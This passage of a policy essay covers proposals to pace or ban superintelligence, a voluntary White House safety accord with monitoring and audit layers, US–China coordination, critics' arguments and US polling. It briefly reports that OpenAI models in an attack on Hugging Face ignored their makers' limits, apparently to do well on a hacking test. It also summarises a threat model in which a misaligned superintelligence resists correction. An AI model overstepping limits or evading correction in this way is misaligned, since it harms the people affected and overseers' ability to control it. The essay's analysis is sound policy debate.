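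The companies' main joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should check it too, and an independent committee of the board should oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

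The accord could help with verification, because it commits both Anthropic and its rivals to outside evaluation. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but they did not agree to limit the pace of development. The accord is voluntary, so it can't change antitrust law, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

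The signers and their allies disagreed about what the accord achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text allows for later laws, and Amodei was still asking for them in November.

### China

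The arithmetic for a company that slows down alone also applies to a country. If American developers are eight months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese developers continue as before, the Americans lose their lead after 16 months and delay the frontier by eight months. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too. But unless the American lead is larger than most people think, Amodei's extra year or two depends on China slowing down as well.

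The American and Chinese governments have made only a small start. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to establish an incident reporting hotline with China, which Amodei praised. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it can't show whether either country is obeying a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

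Amodei also wants to keep tight controls on chip exports, and supports three bills for this purpose. The controls could protect the American lead and so give American companies more time to be careful. But they make an agreement less attractive to China, whose leaders might see a speed limit as a way to keep them permanently behind. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, though it would then lose part of its lead if China cheated.

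The Toda Peace Institute argues that if the danger is as great as Amodei says, a coalition of democracies is not enough. It wants the United Nations General Assembly to start a process for verifying frontier AI, drawing on experience from arms control. It also wants a body with wider legitimacy to restrict the most dangerous systems. This would give more countries a say, but Amodei's narrower coalition could probably agree on rules sooner. A rule among democracies might also give China a definite agreement to join.

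### Too convenient or too weak

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but describes his plan as a series of proposals that "all benefit Anthropic". He thinks Amodei wants governments to require practices that Anthropic already follows, and will revise the plan if it gets in the company's way. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the blogger Rod Trent likewise compares the talk of pacing to a moat, a barrier that protects an established business.

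Rules on testing and auditing could give Anthropic an advantage, since it has already paid for much of the work. But a limit on the speed of development would reach the leading company first and let others catch up, so if Anthropic is ahead, it has more to lose than most of its rivals. The leading companies could still benefit as a group by spending less on the race, and newcomers might struggle to pay for evaluators. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the largest developers and keeping control of the limits.

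Karpf also notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu reports that the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Neither company had stopped raising money to build more powerful AI. Judged by what they have sacrificed to bring about a rule, both companies deserve some credit for the data they have published, and Anthropic for its embedded evaluators, but giving up a lead would be a much larger sacrifice.

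Mowshowitz supports many of Amodei's legislative proposals but thinks the plan is too weak. He says Amodei asserts with little argument that competent work and moderate caution can make the danger very small. He also considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in racing to superintelligence to persuade others to adopt them. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence supports this criticism.

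Amodei replies that current models are an almost endless source of insight into alignment, so even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Nobody knows whether that would be long enough. If it weren't, developers would need a rule that lasted until they solved the problem. Amodei's speed limits could become such a rule if lawmakers allowed further progress only after developers met safety requirements.

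A ban on superintelligence would need many of the same tools as a slowdown, including inspectors, measurements and an agreement with China. Anyone who thinks these tools could slow every developer down therefore has to explain why they couldn't enforce a ban. The best explanation is that the temptation to cheat would grow as the limit became stricter and lasted longer. That would probably make a ban harder to enforce, but inspectors might find it easier to spot a forbidden training run than to judge whether a permitted one was going too fast.

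## What the critics believe, and how many people agree

Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Some of his critics think stopping is the only way for humanity to survive. Others think talk of superintelligence mainly helps companies gain power, or doubt that anyone will build it. Critics also act on their beliefs, by drafting laws and quitting jobs, so their claims should be tested as carefully as the developers' claims.

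### The case for prohibition

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers create an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well in training, not by writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can reliably read the AI's goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI to end up with goals that only resembled the intended ones during training. Evolution, for example, shaped people to seek energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners with almost no energy. They argue that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have little use for humans and could take the resources they live on. It could also defeat any attempt to correct it, so developers would have to get its goals right the first time.

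The comparison with evolution is open to doubt, because developers can test a model and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on a system people can still control reveal little about how it would act once they couldn't. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports each side. OpenAI's models ignored limits that their makers clearly wanted them to respect, but apparently to do well on a hacking test, not to pursue an alien goal.

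Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if one company withdrew, it would achieve little, because the others would continue. But they think governments could stop all of them. In their book, they propose keeping the most advanced chips where inspectors from several countries can watch them. It would be illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without inspection, or to publish research on more efficient AI methods. If a country built a secret data center and diplomacy failed, other countries would have to be ready to destroy it.

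A rough calculation shows why they want to restrict research as well as chips. Eight such chips can perform about 10²³ operations in a year, so training a model that needs 10²⁶ operations would take them a thousand years. But if better algorithms cut the number of operations needed sixfold each year, in less than four years the eight chips would be able to train an equally capable model in one year. If the number only halved each year, reaching that point would take about ten years.

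A much larger group supports a looser demand. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence that October. The AI Safety Newsletter reproduces the text, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed by then. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signers as different as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser.

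To sign the Statement, people only have to think that nobody should build superintelligence yet, not that it means almost certain death. The text leaves out who would judge whether scientists agree, where permitted AI ends and superintelligence begins, and how to enforce the ban. Some signers would probably drop out if the text called for inspectors in every data center and threats of military force.

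A ban would have its own dangers. Officials who could inspect every large computer might abuse that power, and bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country to enforce the ban could start a war. A government might also keep the ban long after researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely, and people would die of diseases it could have cured.

How much of this someone should accept depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Suppose enforcing a ban carried a 5% chance of a nuclear war that killed a quarter of humanity. The expected toll would be 100 million deaths, the same as from a 1.25% risk of extinction. Ignoring any cures lost because of the ban, someone who puts the risk of extinction from superintelligence at 10% should support the ban even if it had only a one-in-four chance of working, while someone who puts the risk at 1% should oppose it. The risk of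 war would be much lower if the United States and China both wanted the ban.

### Inevitability as politics

Other critics think the people who warn of extinction are helping the companies. In December 2025 the magazine *Noema* published *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay by James O’Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork. He argues that people manufacture inevitability, and that when technology leaders claim nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can’t stop us". In his account, executives announce that AGI is near, so investors fund it and researchers go where the money is. Governments put off regulation because they don't want to handicap their own companies. Other kinds of AI research then lose staff and funding, and the forecast starts to come true.

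The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes a similar argument. It thinks talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" that gives governments an excuse to ignore the harm AI is already doing. Companies gain because investors keep paying for computing power. Engineers also become the accepted experts on medicine and schools, instead of nurses and parents. The institute cites the example of Eric Schmidt, who dismissed worries about AI's energy use by saying that people won't coordinate to solve climate change, but AI might solve it.

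Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres trace the goal of AGI to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that they say grew out of twentieth-century eugenics. They would prefer developers to build AI systems for specific tasks, which people can test properly. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labor and claimed they had to be strong because a worse empire was coming. The worse empire corresponds to the reckless rival in the better-hands claim.

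To support this critique, critics have to show that talk of inevitability changes decisions. Good evidence would include cases where officials rejected a policy because they thought AI was unstoppable. Even better evidence would be otherwise similar countries where people talked about AI differently and governments then regulated it differently.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for common themes in 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. An Nvidia executive told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush with no rules. Leach concludes that senators took the idea of inevitability from industry and used it to dismiss a pause.

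The hearings support this only in part. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, two hearings before the Nvidia executive used the image. Blumenthal may just have made a realistic forecast about companies in a gold rush. He also proposed requiring licenses for developers of advanced AI in September 2023, so he hadn't given up on controlling them. Altman's 2017 warning to intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" is better evidence for the critics, because he was asking for billions of dollars at the time.

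O'Sullivan also argues that fear of future catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about extinction made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured only public opinion, however, and concern about extinction could still take up the limited time lawmakers have for present harms.

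The critics are right that companies benefit when people think superintelligence is inevitable, but the belief can also be true. Training costs would still fall and governments would still compete even if executives stopped saying it was inevitable.

Critics can sound deterministic too. *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 conference paper by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, from Marc Andreessen, and from Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. It covers how each describes the future, society, the role of technology and people's ability to change course. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat AI's path as fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy. MIRI proposes a global "off switch", Andreessen proposes free markets, and Gebru's institute proposes community resistance.

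That stretches the meaning of determinism. People who warn that something will happen unless we act usually believe that we can act. Three texts also can't represent three movements, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. They want governments to base rules on observed harms and revise the rules as they learn. This should work well for faulty hiring software, but if a superintelligence escaped control, there might be nobody left to revise the rules.

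### Doubts that superintelligence is coming

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the power claim. Two days after Coxon's resignation became public, when many people were asking whether AI could kill billions, Newport answered in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether it is possible. He thinks it would take many more technical breakthroughs, and that just making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" for people who want to discuss science fiction without the technical details.

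In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will be as important as electricity but will take decades to change the economy, because people and organizations adopt new methods slowly. They also think intelligence matters less than power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that people can limit how much power they give to AI.

Newport's dismissal of self-improvement already looks wrong, though the process is not yet a runaway one. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

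The AI Now Institute complained in 2025 that hard tests such as FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems, only measure whether AI can answer closed questions. It also cited scholars who think AI can't create anything, only remix what people have made. AI has since proved results that no human had. On December 2, 2026, for example, Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades.

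Other results support the doubters. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, the kind of gap Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

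AI seems to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as formal proofs. Nobody knows how soon AI will be as good at work that is harder to check, such as running a company or deciding which research questions matter. By December 2026 it was no longer reasonable to dismiss superintelligence as fantasy, though people could still reasonably doubt that it would arrive within a few years.

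The claim that superintelligence is impossible has much weaker support. One reader of Newport's article argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The reader concluded that no machine could answer every question without human help. But a superintelligence only has to do better than the best humans, and nobody has shown that humans can answer every question either.

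### Whether developers believe what they say

Newport thinks they do believe it, and that this makes them reckless. He blames the Hugging Face attack on people who thought humanity's fate depended on winning a race and so cared less about the damage they did. O'Sullivan thinks the real motive is profit. He points to November 2023, when OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back, and Microsoft offered to hire them.

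Statements from before there was money to make from AI are good evidence of sincerity. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His private emails to Musk that year show he also believed humanity almost definitely couldn't stop AI. He had no AI company to promote yet, although he may already have wanted the status of leading one.

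Some people have also given up jobs or risked money because of their fears. Coxon left a job at one of the world's most valuable companies. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. The companies have made smaller sacrifices, such as OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

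The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* adds that when Altman testified to Congress in 2023, he listed risks such as disinformation and threats to privacy but left out the threat to humanity's existence. Someone who used fear of extinction purely to sell AI would have had little reason to leave it out. But he signed the statement on extinction two weeks later, so he may have been adjusting his message to his audience, which a sincere person might do as well as a cynical one.

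This evidence shows more about whether developers fear AI than about whether they believe they are the right people to build it. Acting on the fear can cost them money, but acting on the belief that they should build AI has made them rich, so their behavior can't show whether they would still believe it if it weren't profitable. A company could prove its sincerity by stepping aside for a more careful rival, as OpenAI promised to do in its Charter, but no frontier company has done so.

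None of this affects how dangerous a superintelligence would be, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. Knowing whether developers are sincere is more useful for predicting how they would respond to a law. An executive who exaggerates the danger for profit will probably stop building superintelligence when doing so becomes unprofitable, but one who believes humanity's survival depends on building it first has a reason to look for a way around the law.

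### What researchers and the public think

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the answers show that many researchers take the danger seriously.

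Grace and colleagues also asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower than the current pace, 27% the current pace and 38% faster. Those answers are three years old, and AI has advanced much faster since.

The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This supports Newport's remark about bigger language models. But companies also develop new methods, so the survey doesn't show that most researchers thought AGI was far away.

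The American public is warier. The most detailed poll is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. The organizers of the Statement published the poll three days before the Statement itself. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarizes the results. According to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), the firm asked voters about superintelligence again a year later. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover the pace of development.

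| Source | Who answered, and when | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, September 29 to October 5, 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 17–23, 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly; 19% at about the right pace; 2% too slowly |
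| Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters, late September 2026 | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, results published September 30, 2026 | What should US AI companies do about the pace of development? (four options) | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |

Support for stopping depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. Only 30% chose stopping when they could choose slowing down instead. When Bryson Gillette asked about an immediate pause as a separate question, 64% supported it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported similar support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence.

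People also tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. Among the AI workers in the 2025 survey, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Polls that make people choose are more informative. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that in June 2026 voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

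Most Americans therefore seem to want slower, more closely regulated AI development, which is closer to Amodei's pacing than to Yudkowsky and Soares's ban. Still, roughly three in ten want it to stop, and hardly anyone wants it to go faster. These polls covered only Americans, and a worldwide ban would also need support in China.

The 2025 survey came closest to asking about inevitability. When Bryson Gillette asked how superhuman AI would develop, 67% expected people to build it and 23% expected technical limits or governments to prevent it. However, someone can expect superintelligence without thinking it is unstoppable. Since 67% expected superhuman AI and 64% didn't want it under present conditions, at least 31% of adults held both views.

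Americans who knew more about what AI could already do were more likely to expect superhuman AI. But they were also more likely to consider possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it, with 79% saying so, compared with 48% of those who knew least.

### Getting used to what seems certain

People can come to like a change because they can't avoid it. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, describes three studies of people's opinions before and after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably once it had begun, and Ontarians did the same with new limits on smoking.

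The third study followed 621 Americans around Donald Trump's first inauguration. Afterwards, they were nearly twice as likely to report a more positive attitude towards him as a more negative one, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. This was true even of people who had learned nothing new about Trump and disliked how he had handled the inauguration. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin attributes this to "twisting our perceptions to make ourselves feel better".

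People may also accept a change more readily when it seems certain. In a 2012 experiment, Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some people that lower speed limits in cities would definitely take effect, and others that the limits would probably take effect. The first group liked the change more than people who were told nothing about its chances, and the second group liked it less. If people respond to AI in the same way, a company that calls superintelligence inevitable may win some of them over, while one that calls it likely may provoke resistance.

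But superintelligence is very different from a speed limit, because it has no start date and people who regretted it might not be able to reverse it. The effect also varies between issues. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's Roe v. Wade decision, but that attitudes shifted less after the court legalized same-sex marriage. People are more likely to get used to AI one model at a time. Someone who objected to a new system before its release may find reasons to like it a month afterward, and then object to the next one.

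Laurin's findings should also encourage people who want to restrain AI, because two of her three studies were about bans. If the effect applies to AI, a law against building superintelligence would probably become more popular as soon as it came into force.
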